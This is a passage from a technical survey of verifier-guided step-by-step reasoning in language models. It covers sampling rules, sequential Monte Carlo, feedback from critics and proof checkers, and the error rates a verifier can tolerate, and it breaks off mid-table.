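The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the choice. For the whole chain to be correct, the new step must be right, and so must everything after it. The second factor therefore splits in two:

p(step | prefix, chain correct) ∝ P × V × Q

P is the probability that the generator writes this step, V is the step's correctness, and Q is the probability that the rest of the chain is correct given this step. Fadeeva and colleagues prove a more general version, in which an exponent sets the verifier's weight. GRACE's derivation assumes that only the current step matters, so it gives P × V.

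P needs no calculation if the candidates come from the generator, because it produces likely steps more often. P also keeps the chain close to text that the generator can continue well. V removes false steps, and Q removes true steps that don't help reach the answer. The table applies the rule to three possible first steps in the 7^100 problem, again with invented numbers. "Share" is the probability of choosing each step under the rule.

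| Candidate step | P | V | Q | P × V × Q | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 7 = 49, and 49 × 7 = 343. Keep multiplying." | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.099 | 25% |
| "The last digits repeat: 7, 9, 3, 1." | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.289 | 73% |
| "7 × 7 × 7 = 353, which ends in 3." | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.010 | 2% |

Without a verifier, the generator would most often start multiplying. P × V would raise the frequency of this choice to 55%, because the multiplication is correct and the main alternative is slightly less certain. With P × Q, the generator would choose the false step 33% of the time, because a chain containing it still has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

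Whether that last result is a fault depends on the goal. If only the final answer has to be right and Q is the true prefix value, P × Q is the exact rule, and Golowich and Rohatgi and colleagues adopt it as their target. A wrong step usually lowers the prefix value, so also multiplying by V penalises the step twice. Including V makes sense if the reasoning itself has to be sound, or if the value estimate is poor enough that a second signal helps.

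Accept-or-resample follows the ideal rule exactly if the acceptance probability is the true V × Q. Best-of-K and beam search do not sample from the ideal rule. Sequential Monte Carlo with true prefix values approaches the P × Q version as the number of chains grows, but it may need many chains. Golowich and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the number of steps and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chains. For ten steps, with a perfect verifier and an ideal rule that never more than doubles a step's probability, guaranteeing an error under 10% takes 20,000 chains. With 32 chains, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it provides no guarantee.

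An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, and in their experiments 32 chains were enough for sequential Monte Carlo to beat best-of-32 on most problems in a set of 500. But a closer match between the verifier's scores and the ideal distribution did not predict higher accuracy on mathematics, and a worse match often went with higher accuracy. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) focuses on a different property, the Bellman error, which is roughly the gap between a prefix's score and the score implied by its possible next steps. If that gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the chain's length, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows polynomially with length, while unguided sampling would need exponentially more.

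### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues turned the three-factor rule into an algorithm that limits the number of proposals and ends with a vote. Its trust exponent κ (α in the paper) sets the verifier's influence, which is zero at κ = 0 and grows as κ increases.

1. Sample one next step from the generator.
2. Compute its acceptance probability, w = (V × Q)^κ.
3. Accept the step with probability w. If it fails, set it aside and sample another, up to C proposals in total.
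4. If all C proposals fail, choose one of them with probability proportional to w / (1 − w).
5. Continue until the chain is complete.
6. Build N chains independently in this way and return the most common answer.

In the main experiments, N and C were both 5. V came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and Q came from a copy of that model whose last four layers the researchers had retrained to predict prefix value. When they held N × C at 36 and varied the split, six or nine chains usually did best.

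The fallback in line 4 has to correct for a bias, because good steps usually pass and are therefore underrepresented among failed proposals. A step with w = 0.9, for example, fails only one time in ten. The fallback corrects for this by weighting each failed step by w / (1 − w), which gives 9 for this step and 0.43 for a step with w = 0.3.

#### What the guarantee covers

Let Z be the average acceptance probability over the generator's proposals. The probability that all C proposals are rejected is (1 − Z)^C. If one is accepted, the theorem shows that it follows the ideal distribution exactly. If none is accepted, the fallback only approximates that distribution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/C. The error for one step is therefore at most a constant times (1 − Z)^C / C, and these errors add up over the chain.

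In the 7^100 example, Z is 0.40 at κ = 1, so five proposals all fail 8% of the time. At κ = 10, Z drops to 0.11 and the figure rises to 54%. Measured rates were high even at κ = 1:

| κ | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 44% | 46% |
| 5 | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 20% | 81% | 67% |
| 20 | 26% | 85% | 71% |

The exact part of the guarantee therefore covers just over half of all steps at κ = 1 and a third at κ = 10, which had the best average accuracy. The rates were by far the lowest on MATH, the only benchmark from the same source as the verifier's training problems.

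The theorem also assumes that w is the exact weight, which is not true for κ above 1, even with perfect estimates of V and Q. The exact rule raises the verifier's score for each possible continuation to the power κ and then averages the results, whereas the algorithm applies the power to Q, which is already an average. Suppose a prefix leads to a fully correct continuation half the time and to a worthless one otherwise. At κ = 10, the exact future factor is 0.5, while the algorithm uses 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The algorithm therefore penalizes uncertain prefixes far more than its target distribution does. It may still be a good method at high κ, but the theorem does little to explain its results there.

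At high κ, the algorithm can also come close to always picking the highest-scoring candidate. In the 7^100 example with κ = 10, the step about repeating digits appears among the five proposals 85% of the time and is almost always chosen when it does. Best-of-5 would make nearly the same choices. The two rules differ more when candidates have similar scores. At κ = 10, a step with V × Q = 0.95 has a weight of 0.60 and one with 0.90 has a weight of 0.35, so the lower-scoring step still has a substantial chance of being chosen.

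#### Which signal does the work

The researchers removed each verifier signal in turn and measured average accuracy over the five benchmarks:

| Acceptance probability | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| V^κ | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Q^κ | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| (V × Q)^κ | 61.9% | 63.1% |

Using both signals beat the better single signal at each setting, but only by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The paper reports an uncertainty of about 0.3 points for the combined results. Since Q took extra training and requires a second verifier output at every step, a developer who already has a good step verifier could reasonably start with V alone.

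Changing the selection rule made a larger difference than adding a signal. V alone gave 46.0% accuracy when it guided beam search (the result reported earlier), 57.0% when the surviving chains of the same beam search voted, and 61.8% here. In beam search without a vote, adding V to Q lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 53.6%. How the researchers combined step scores along a chain mattered much less. Beam search with V stayed between 45.8% and 46.7% whether they used the product, the minimum or the mean.

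### What noisy scores do to each rule

When verifier scores are imperfect, the highest-scoring candidate is often the step whose score is most inflated. Joo and Klabjan analyse this problem for dead ends, meaning prefixes that can no longer lead to the right answer. Choosing the highest-scoring prefix fails whenever even one dead end outscores every prefix that can still succeed, and each extra dead end in the pool adds another chance of failure.

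To illustrate the effect of sampling, suppose the verifier scores one good candidate and three bad ones at each step. The good candidate scores 0.90. Each bad candidate normally scores 0.10 but has a 5% chance of scoring 0.95 by mistake.

| Selection rule | Chance of choosing the good step |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 86% |
| In proportion to the score (κ = 1) | 70% |
| In proportion to the score to the power 10 | 91% |
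| In proportion to the score to the power 20 | 89% |

Sampling at κ = 1 is worse than taking the maximum, because it gives clearly bad steps a 25% chance even when the verifier is right. At κ = 10 those steps have almost no chance, while a good step scored slightly below an overrated bad one is still chosen about a third of the time. Over ten steps, the chance that every choice is correct is 38% at κ = 10 and 21% with the maximum. This advantage depends on the bad step's inflated score being only slightly higher than the good step's. If bad steps scored 0.95 and good ones 0.60, no exponent would help much.

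Average accuracy for Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency follows a similar curve, with 59.5% at κ = 1, 61.9% at 5, 63.1% at 10 and 62.5% at 20. A stability bound in the same paper suggests a risk in trusting the verifier heavily. If the verifier's score for a whole chain is never off by more than about 10%, the resulting distribution over chains can shift by at most 5% at κ = 1, but by as much as 46% at κ = 10.

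#### Losing variety

In beam search, a verifier's mistake can spread from one chain to all of them, since the descendants of an overrated prefix can fill the entire beam. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the probability that two coin flips give more heads than five flips, which requires adding three cases. The chain that beam search followed listed the cases correctly but then calculated the first one three times under different headings, while the value estimate rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

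The researchers measured variety as the average difference in wording between two chains for the same problem, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 MATH problems, independent sampling scored 0.49, beam search with V 0.15, and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency 0.28. At least one of the five chains was correct on 78 problems with beam search and on 85 with Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency at κ = 5. Raising κ from 5 to 10 reduced variety only slightly, to 0.277. This suggests much of the variety comes from building the chains separately, so that an error in one can't displace the others, and less from randomness within each step.

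Sequential Monte Carlo is more exposed to verifier errors because its chains compete with one another. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that process reward models gave high scores to partial solutions that were unlikely to succeed. Early in the reasoning, when scores should barely differ, a few chains received most of the weight and the sampler dropped the rest. Runs with a larger effective sample size were more accurate.

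Their fix makes the chains' chances of being drawn more equal during each chain's first half, whenever the effective sample size is at most half the number of chains. An optional addition samples one trial step from each chain, uses the step's score to adjust that chain's weight, and then deletes the step. Without this addition, the fix raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 128 MATH problems from 60.2% to 66.4%, a gain of eight problems, compared with a gain of one problem for a 7-billion-parameter model.

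#### Is sampling better than picking the maximum?

In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue for sampling because the single highest-scoring chain is very sensitive to errors in the scores, while the broad range of probable chains changes much less. They treat each score as a probability of acceptance, and report that accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with extra computation than with deterministic search. The lead was smaller in later tests by Giannone and colleagues, whose standard version of sequential Monte Carlo beat beam search in four of eight comparisons, lost three and tied one. When Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the verifier's scores, beam search lost more accuracy than their own sampling method on science questions, but the pattern varied between benchmarks.

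Sampling can let small errors build up along the chain. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the task is to write a string of the letters a, b and c without using c, and the verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. Accept-or-resample should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a 52.4% of the time. The bias is hard to see in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, a difference of almost five standard deviations. Every string still obeys the rule, so the error doesn't matter to someone who wants any correct answer. It does matter when the verifier's bias favours wrong steps, and the researchers address this by letting the system delete steps as well as add them.

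Joo and Klabjan get variety without random draws. They keep the beam but choose its members as a group, favoring prefixes that score high and differ from one another. A prefix with a falsely high score can then enter the beam without near-copies of it filling the other places. The method requires no retraining and improved on standard guided search by 17 to 35% on average. It came first in 14 of 16 settings against all the baselines, including methods that score only finished solutions.

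## Steering by written feedback

Choosing among candidate steps works only if the generator proposes a good one. Suppose a generator is looking for the last digit of 7^100, and each proposal has a 2% chance of using the repeating cycle in the last digits of powers of 7. Five proposals will include that step only about 10% of the time. The rest of the time, even a perfect verifier has no good step to choose. Adding a written comment to the generator's context, such as "you only need the last digit", could make it much more likely to propose using the cycle.

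A written comment can explain what is wrong with a step, whereas a score of 0 doesn't distinguish an arithmetic error like "3 × 12 = 38" from a misread question. But a comment helps only if the generator acts on it, while a system can delete a badly scored step directly.

### One turn of Guided Verifier

Guided Verifier handles questions that come with an image, mostly mathematics problems with diagrams. Its generator and verifier both start as copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that takes images and text.

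1. The generator receives the image, the question, all its earlier steps and the verifier's latest comment. It writes the next step.
2. The verifier receives the image, the question and the whole chain, including the new step, but none of its own earlier comments.
3. The verifier writes a critique and a score, which is 1 if it considers the step sound and 0 if it finds something false or made up.
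4. The new comment replaces the old one in the generator's context, and the next turn begins. The verifier ends the dialogue once it has accepted a final answer.

Sun and colleagues show the generator only the latest comment so that old corrections don't clutter its context. They also hide the verifier's earlier comments from the verifier itself to prevent confirmation bias. A verifier that could see its own request for a step might approve the step because it matched the request, even if the step contradicted the image. In a comparison during training, versions that kept earlier comments levelled off at 70% and 71% accuracy, while the standard design peaked at 75%.

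Besides checking the work, the verifier is instructed to explain each error and suggest a direction, and to set a small next goal after each correct step. It is told not to solve the problem, but it sometimes does. In one printed dialogue, the problem is to find how far a line must turn to become parallel to another. The generator answers 50°, and the verifier replies with the correct answer, 20°. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a second model work on the problem.

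### The training data

Sun and colleagues trained the verifier on CoRe, a set of 2,792 simulated dialogues between a solver and a guide, each about a different image. GPT-4o judged every solver step ten times. A step was labelled "valid" if at least seven judgements were favourable and "invalid" if at most three were. The researchers discarded steps with four to six favourable judgements. This left about 26,000 labels, of which 5% were "invalid".

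Repeated judging removes labels that GPT-4o gives inconsistently, but it doesn't catch consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o misreads a diagram the same way every time, the wrong label gets ten votes out of ten and is kept. The researchers also dropped any dialogue in which more than 15% of the steps were invalid. The remaining dialogues contain an average of 0.5 invalid steps, so a verifier that approved every step would agree with about 95% of the labels. The verifier therefore had little training on chains that go badly wrong, which most need correction.

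### Training the generator with the verifier present

The next stage trains the generator by reinforcement learning while the verifier stays fixed. For each geometry problem, the generator produces eight chains with the verifier commenting throughout. Each chain receives a reward of 0.8 for a correct final answer, up to 0.1 depending on the share of steps the verifier approved, and 0.1 for correct formatting. Training then makes chains with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

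In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain with an early mistake usually ends in a wrong answer, so training only discourages it. When the verifier is present during training, its comments may help the generator correct the mistake, and the generator then gets a reward for recovering.

However, the reward applies to the whole chain, so it also reinforces the original mistake. Only the small penalty for flagged steps counteracts this. In a five-step chain, one flagged step reduces the reward by 0.02, so making a mistake and being corrected still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues expect the penalty to make the generator rely less on the verifier as it improves, but a penalty this small outweighs the benefit of the verifier's help only when that benefit is very small.

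### Where the gain came from

The table shows accuracy on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams. "Original" means the model before any of this training.

| Generator | Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 46.83% |
| Original | Original | 45.69% |
| Original | Trained on CoRe | 47.23% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | 47.77% |
| Trained in the loop | Original | 49.62% |
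| Trained in the loop | Trained on CoRe | 51.07% |

Adding an untrained verifier made the original generator slightly worse, and adding the trained one improved it by only 0.40 points. Training the generator in the loop added 3.84 points, about nine-tenths of the total gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a verifier gained 0.94 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. Comments helped a smaller generator more: with 4-billion-parameter models, the trained verifier raised the original generator's score from 43.76% to 46.98%, and training the generator in the loop raised that to 50.53%.

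It is unclear from these figures whether the generator became better at solving problems or only better at using comments. The paper describes a test of the loop-trained generator alone, which would help distinguish the two, but gives no result for it. The generator kept most of its gain when the original model replaced the trained verifier, so the improvement did not depend mainly on CoRe-quality comments at test time.

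The paper's text also claims that the trained verifier outperforms GPT-4o in the same role. Its table shows the opposite on MathVerse, where GPT-4o reached 52.34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53.55%. The trained verifier beat GPT-4o on MMMU, a broader set of questions with images, by 72.11% to 71.11%.

Sun and colleagues make a better case that solving problems and checking solutions are different skills. They used successive training checkpoints of the generator as the verifier. Accuracy ranged from 46.93% to 49.62%, with no upward trend as the generator improved.

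### When a comment is wrong

A false alarm during selection usually requires only another sample, but a wrong comment also changes the context for the next step. Suppose the generator in the pens problem correctly writes "36 − 5 = 31", and the verifier returns a comment that the shop sold those 5 pens too. A generator that follows this comment will go back to 36 and answer 72 dollars.

Sun and colleagues print a similar dialogue, with the original model as verifier. The problem is to find an angle at a circle's edge, given a 110° angle where two chords cross inside the circle. The generator correctly wrote that the crossing point need not be the centre, so the rule that halves a central angle might not apply. The verifier replied that this was too complicated and suggested halving 110°. The generator then answered 55°, but the correct answer was 35°.

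The paper describes two kinds of failure with the trained verifier. In the first, the verifier hallucinates a visual detail and leads a correct reasoning chain into error. The printed example instead shows the verifier missing an error that the generator had already made. The task is to count the baseballs in four buckets, and the correct answer is 20. The generator wrote that each bucket held 6, and the verifier accepted this count and told it to multiply by 4.

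In the second kind, the verifier rejects a valid solution because it expected another method. In the example, the generator correctly found an angle of 40° and defended its answer when the verifier objected, so the mistake only added one turn. The critique and the score can also conflict. In one dialogue, the trained verifier called the generator's theorem hallucinated but still scored the step as sound.

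### Rewriting a step

Guided Verifier leaves a flagged step in the chain, while *SAFE* has the generator rewrite it. Each step in SAFE must state one fact that links two things named in the source documents, which makes the step easy to check. If the verifier rejects a step, it diagnoses the error and suggests how to fix it, and the generator can retry up to three times.

Across five generators and three sets of questions, average accuracy was 76.7% with no verifier, 75.2% when each generator checked its own steps, and 85.6% with a separately trained verifier. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had removed the 3 to 14% of questions whose answers they could not trace to a chain of facts in the documents.

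They also tested the two parts of the comment separately:

| Generator | No verifier | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

Guidance on what to do next accounted for most of the improvement. The three generators were 14 points apart without a verifier and less than a point apart with the full comments. If the verifier had only caught errors, the weaker generators would probably have stayed further behind. The guidance probably also supplied facts or directions these generators would not have found alone.

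Stronger generators gained less. In a test with 300 questions, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Generators also sometimes failed to follow correct guidance and repeated the same mistake.

In *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic comments on a finished solution and the generator then rewrites it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a fine-tuned critic raised accuracy by 7.34 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.10 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than from the critique.

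### Returning to an earlier step

Rewriting the step that looks wrong is not enough if the error began earlier, so *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restarts failed chains from several points, but only during training. When a chain ends in a wrong answer, the verifier finds the first wrong step. The generator then restarts from just before that step and from every earlier step, with the verifier's comments in its context. Training rewards the restarts that reach the right answer.

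They varied the restart points and the comments separately and measured accuracy on 500 competition problems.

| Restart points | Comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | No | 74.6% |
| First wrong step | No | 74.8% |
| First wrong step | Yes | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the first wrong one | No | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the first wrong one | Yes | 84.6% |

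Comments added 3.7 points when the generator restarted only from the wrong step and 5.5 when it restarted from every step. A rival method that turned the verifier's judgements into numerical rewards reached 81.4%. The two verifiers were about equally accurate throughout training, so a better verifier can't explain the 3.2-point gap. But the rival method had no restarts, so the comparisons within the table better isolate the effect of the comments. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, at 70.4% versus 69.2%.

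The generator took these tests without a verifier, so it had learned something it could use alone. Guided Verifier lacks this kind of evidence. Progress on the hardest problems was modest. On problems the generator had never solved, restarts with comments succeeded 6.8% of the time.

Poor comments did little harm in this setting. Even with a verifier that had no joint training, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training uses problems with known answers, so if a bad comment makes every restart fail, the generator learns nothing from it. A system solving a new problem has no known answer to check against, so it can't discard the effects of a bad comment this way.

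### Comments from running code

A program can supply comments that are much less likely to be wrong. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets the generator reason in its own format. At regular intervals, a copy of the model reads the chain and extracts what a program needs to check, such as the moves made so far in a maze. The generator keeps writing during the check, so if the program finds a violation, the system deletes everything written since the copy was made, inserts a comment and lets the generator continue. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system returns "no solution".

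This removes text that might have built on the error, but the error came before the copy, so it stays in the context. On mazes, the first comment still raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.88. Bhat and colleagues also compared checks during the reasoning with checks of the final answer alone, using the same programs and up to four attempts. Checking during the reasoning gave 97.9% on mazes, against 88.8% for checking only the final answer. On a code-writing benchmark, the figures were 76.5% and 64.0%.

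Their largest gain came on a simulated telecom support desk, where the share of tasks completed rose from 32% to 88%. Checks that a language model wrote from the company's policy document raised it only to 42%. It reached 71% after the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added rules that the document had left out. The rest of the gain came from checking whether the agent had made the tool calls its task required. Writing good checks thus required knowing how agents fail at this job.

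Bhat and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model where a chain is either right or wrong at each step, comments never lower the chance of being right if two conditions hold. First, a comment must repair a wrong chain at least as often as the generator would repair it unaided. Second, either the verifier never flags a right chain, or a needless comment leaves the chain right at least as often as no comment would. If a generator readily changes its reasoning when criticized, needless comments could make its right chains go wrong more often, so the verifier would have to avoid false alarms. The maze checker nearly did, because the model extracted the wrong information from only 0.04% of maze states.

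### Error messages from a proof checker

When the proof checker Lean rejects a proof, it returns an error message that a system can add to the chain. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) includes an example in which Lean reports a type mismatch and the model then writes a correct proof.

Applying this to ordinary reasoning is much harder, because the model first has to translate its steps into Lean. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model wrote a full Lean proof after each chain of thought. Only 13.77% of these proofs passed on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on another. Many of the proofs that passed used a single automatic command and had little to do with the model's reasoning steps.

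Even for Lean proofs, giving a model a correct error message may work no better than having it start again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, took hard theorems that a model had failed to prove and varied the prompt's contents. Each model made four new attempts per theorem, and the table counts theorems with at least one success. In every row except the first, the prompt also included a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.

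| Prompt includes | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request for a proof | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 16 |
| Error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's error message without the failed proof | 39 | 32 |
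| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The failed proof caused most of the harm. DeepSeek-Prover copied it exactly in 60.8% of new attempts, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. A failed proof of another theorem had no such effect, so the problem was the model's own attempt at the same theorem rather than bad Lean code in general. The copying fits Cai and colleagues' warning that recovery in these systems often degrades into repeated retries.

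With Qwen, the correct error message made up for most of the damage and a message from another problem helped much less, so the content of the feedback mattered, at least while the failed proof was present. Most of the benefit came from 50 theorems whose failed proofs used syntax from an older version of Lean. On those, the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number solved rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the messages, perhaps because they flagged outdated names whose replacements were introduced after its training.

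Longer runs gave repair no advantage either. On 11 theorems with up to 64 attempts each, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept its failed proofs and their error messages, and in 62.8% when it started afresh every time. With so few theorems, that gap could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover, on its own set of 11, succeeded in 24.5% of runs with the failed proofs and error messages and 75.3% without them, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

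These experiments used whole proofs and models not specially trained in repair, so they may overstate the harm of leaving one short wrong step in a chain. Like the running-total experiments, they still support deleting the rejected step before the generator continues. A developer should also test whether the comment then gives better results than a fresh attempt.

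## How accurate the verifier has to be

A verifier's miss rate, δ, is the probability that it accepts a wrong step, and its false rejection rate, α, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. How much of either error a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to a rejection. With the same verifier, a 20-step chain can be correct 10% or 71% of the time depending on that response, compared with 36% for the generator alone.

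### When a rejected step is lost

Sun and colleagues prove a short theorem about guided chains. Without a verifier, all T steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^T, the no-recovery formula from earlier. With a verifier, a wrong step stays in the chain only if the generator makes a mistake (probability ε) and the verifier then misses it (probability δ). The error rate per step drops to εδ, so

P(all T steps right) = (1 − εδ)^T

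This holds even if the generator's and verifier's failures are correlated, because δ is the verifier's miss rate on the errors this generator makes. If the two models share blind spots, δ is higher.

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.3 and T = 20, verifier guidance raises the chance of a flawless chain from 36% to 74%. Success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly, although the theorem's title describes "exponential suppression" of error propagation. For the same risk of failure, a guided chain can be about 1/δ times as long as an unguided one, or 3.3 times in this example.

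The theorem assumes that the generator replaces every caught error with a right step, and that the verifier never rejects a right one. Sun and colleagues relax the second assumption in an appendix. A step then ends up right if the generator got it right and the verifier approved it, or if the generator got it wrong and the verifier caught it:

P(step right) = (1 − ε)(1 − α) + ε(1 − δ)

A right step that the verifier rejects counts as lost. Guidance beats the generator's own rate of 1 − ε only if

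ε(1 − δ) > (1 − ε)α

The verifier has to catch more errors than it creates, which is hard when the generator is good. At ε = 0.05, right steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a verifier with δ = 0.3 must keep α, the share of right steps it rejects, below 3.7%. Even a verifier that catches every error does harm if α exceeds 5.3%. At ε = 0.01, the limit on α for δ = 0.3 is 0.7%.

With α = 0.1, each step is right 89% of the time, but the whole chain is right only 10% of the time, compared with 36% without a verifier.

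Written feedback can work this way, since a needless objection can lead the generator to abandon correct reasoning. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, Sun and colleagues' untrained verifier lowered accuracy on geometry questions from 67.3% to 63.5% but raised it on algebra questions from 64.1% to 69.8%. The break-even condition may have held for algebra and failed for geometry, though accuracy alone can't confirm that.

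### When the system tries again

A false rejection does much less damage if the system deletes the rejected step and samples another. With the same rates as before, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The step is right and the verifier accepts it: 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.
- The step is wrong and the verifier accepts it: 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%.
- The verifier rejects the step: 13%.

The system repeats the third outcome until it gets one of the others, so

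P(accepted step is right) = (1 − ε)(1 − α) / [(1 − ε)(1 − α) + εδ]

This is 85.5/87, or 98.3%, and a 20-step chain is right 71% of the time.

The formula is easier to use as odds. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that a step is right by (1 − α)/δ, which is 3 in this example, so odds of 19 to 1 become 57 to 1. Guidance helps whenever 1 − α > δ, that is, when the verifier accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. Even a poor verifier can meet this condition, which doesn't depend on the generator's error rate.

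Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for whole solutions and adds a limit on the number of attempts. Applied to steps, with a chain failing if the verifier rejects every attempt at a step, it gives:

| Attempts allowed per step | 20-step chain right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 68% |
| No limit | 71% |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing one extra attempt. The single-attempt figure is lower than the earlier 10% because nothing here corrects the errors that the verifier catches.

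Iyengar found the same effect in real data from software agents. On 492 of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, one agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs on its first try. When the system submitted a fix only if a language-model verifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being right, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no verifier when only one attempt was allowed, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

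The best threshold depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a stricter setting lowers δ from 0.3 to 0.05 but raises α from 0.1 to 0.4. If a rejection ends the chain, almost no 20-step chain succeeds. With unlimited retries, 92% succeed, at an average of 1.75 attempts per step.

These calculations assume that each retry has an independent chance of acceptance, but in practice false rejections can cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. It found that 88 to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task, where retrying can't help.

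Suppose the verifier rejects every right version of one step in ten and never rejects a right step elsewhere. Its average α is still 0.1. With unlimited retries, however, only wrong versions of those difficult steps are ever accepted, and the chain succeeds 9% of the time instead of 71%. Stopping after five attempts and keeping one of the rejected proposals at random raises the success rate to about 61%, because most of the rejected proposals are right. A loop therefore needs a retry limit and a sensible fallback.

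### Hard steps

An error rate of 5% is an average, and a chain may contain one step where the generator is usually wrong. If ε = 0.9 at that step, the odds of a correct proposal are 1 to 9. The same verifier raises these odds to 1 to 3, so a step it accepts is correct only 25% of the time.

Further attempts don't raise that figure, since every proposal goes through the same filter. A chain with 19 ordinary steps and one of these hard ones succeeds 18% of the time, compared with 4% without a verifier, but the hard step still fails in three chains out of four. Making that step 95% reliable would require a ratio (1 − α)/δ of 171 instead of 3. If α stayed at 0.1, the verifier could miss only about one error in 200.

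Taking a majority vote among several judges did not raise the ratio when Iyengar tested it on whole answers. The test used eight language models as judges and picked one at random for each call. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a single call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.84. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.79, and the system's success rate barely changed. At least six of the eight judges had accepted a third of the wrong answers, so a majority vote usually accepted those answers too.

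On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates to choose from. A forecast based on the judges' average accuracy had predicted a gain of 10 points. The average was misleading because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty.

### Choosing the highest score

The calculations so far assume a verifier that accepts or rejects one step at a time. Beam search and best-of-K compare scores instead, which adds the problem described earlier that the highest-scoring step is often overrated.

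Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model this with one right candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The right candidate's true quality is higher by Δ. Each score equals true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The right candidate gets one draw of the noise, so its score is correct on average. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws, and the best of those exceeds their true quality by roughly

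σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

As n grows, this bonus grows too, and it eventually equals Δ. Solving for n gives the predicted limit on useful candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, a beam of k chains produces k candidates per chain, or k² in all, so the widest useful beam is the square root of n, rounded down. The last column below is calculated from the same model for a pool of 16 candidates.

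| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Widest useful beam | Top score is right, with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 59% |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | 70% |

Because of the exponential, the limit is very sensitive to the quality of the scores. Raising the ratio from 2 to 2.33, a 17% improvement, nearly doubles the limit.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that search beyond the limit is expected to make results worse, but their model doesn't quite support this. With 16 candidates, a random pick is right 6% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring candidate is right much more often, even at Δ/σ = 1. At the limit, the best wrong candidate scores roughly as high as the right one on average, so the scores are unreliable but still better than picking at random. For search to do worse than a random pick in this model, Δ would have to be negative, which means that wrong steps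 score higher than right ones on average. This corresponds to a verifier with 1 − α below δ.

The experiments tested the idea on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters and beams of one to four chains. One set of runs used the classifier from Math-Shepherd as the verifier. The other used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the generator's own probabilities, and favoured the chains with the lowest perplexity.

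| Generator | PRM: one chain | PRM: four chains | Perplexity: one chain | Perplexity: four chains |
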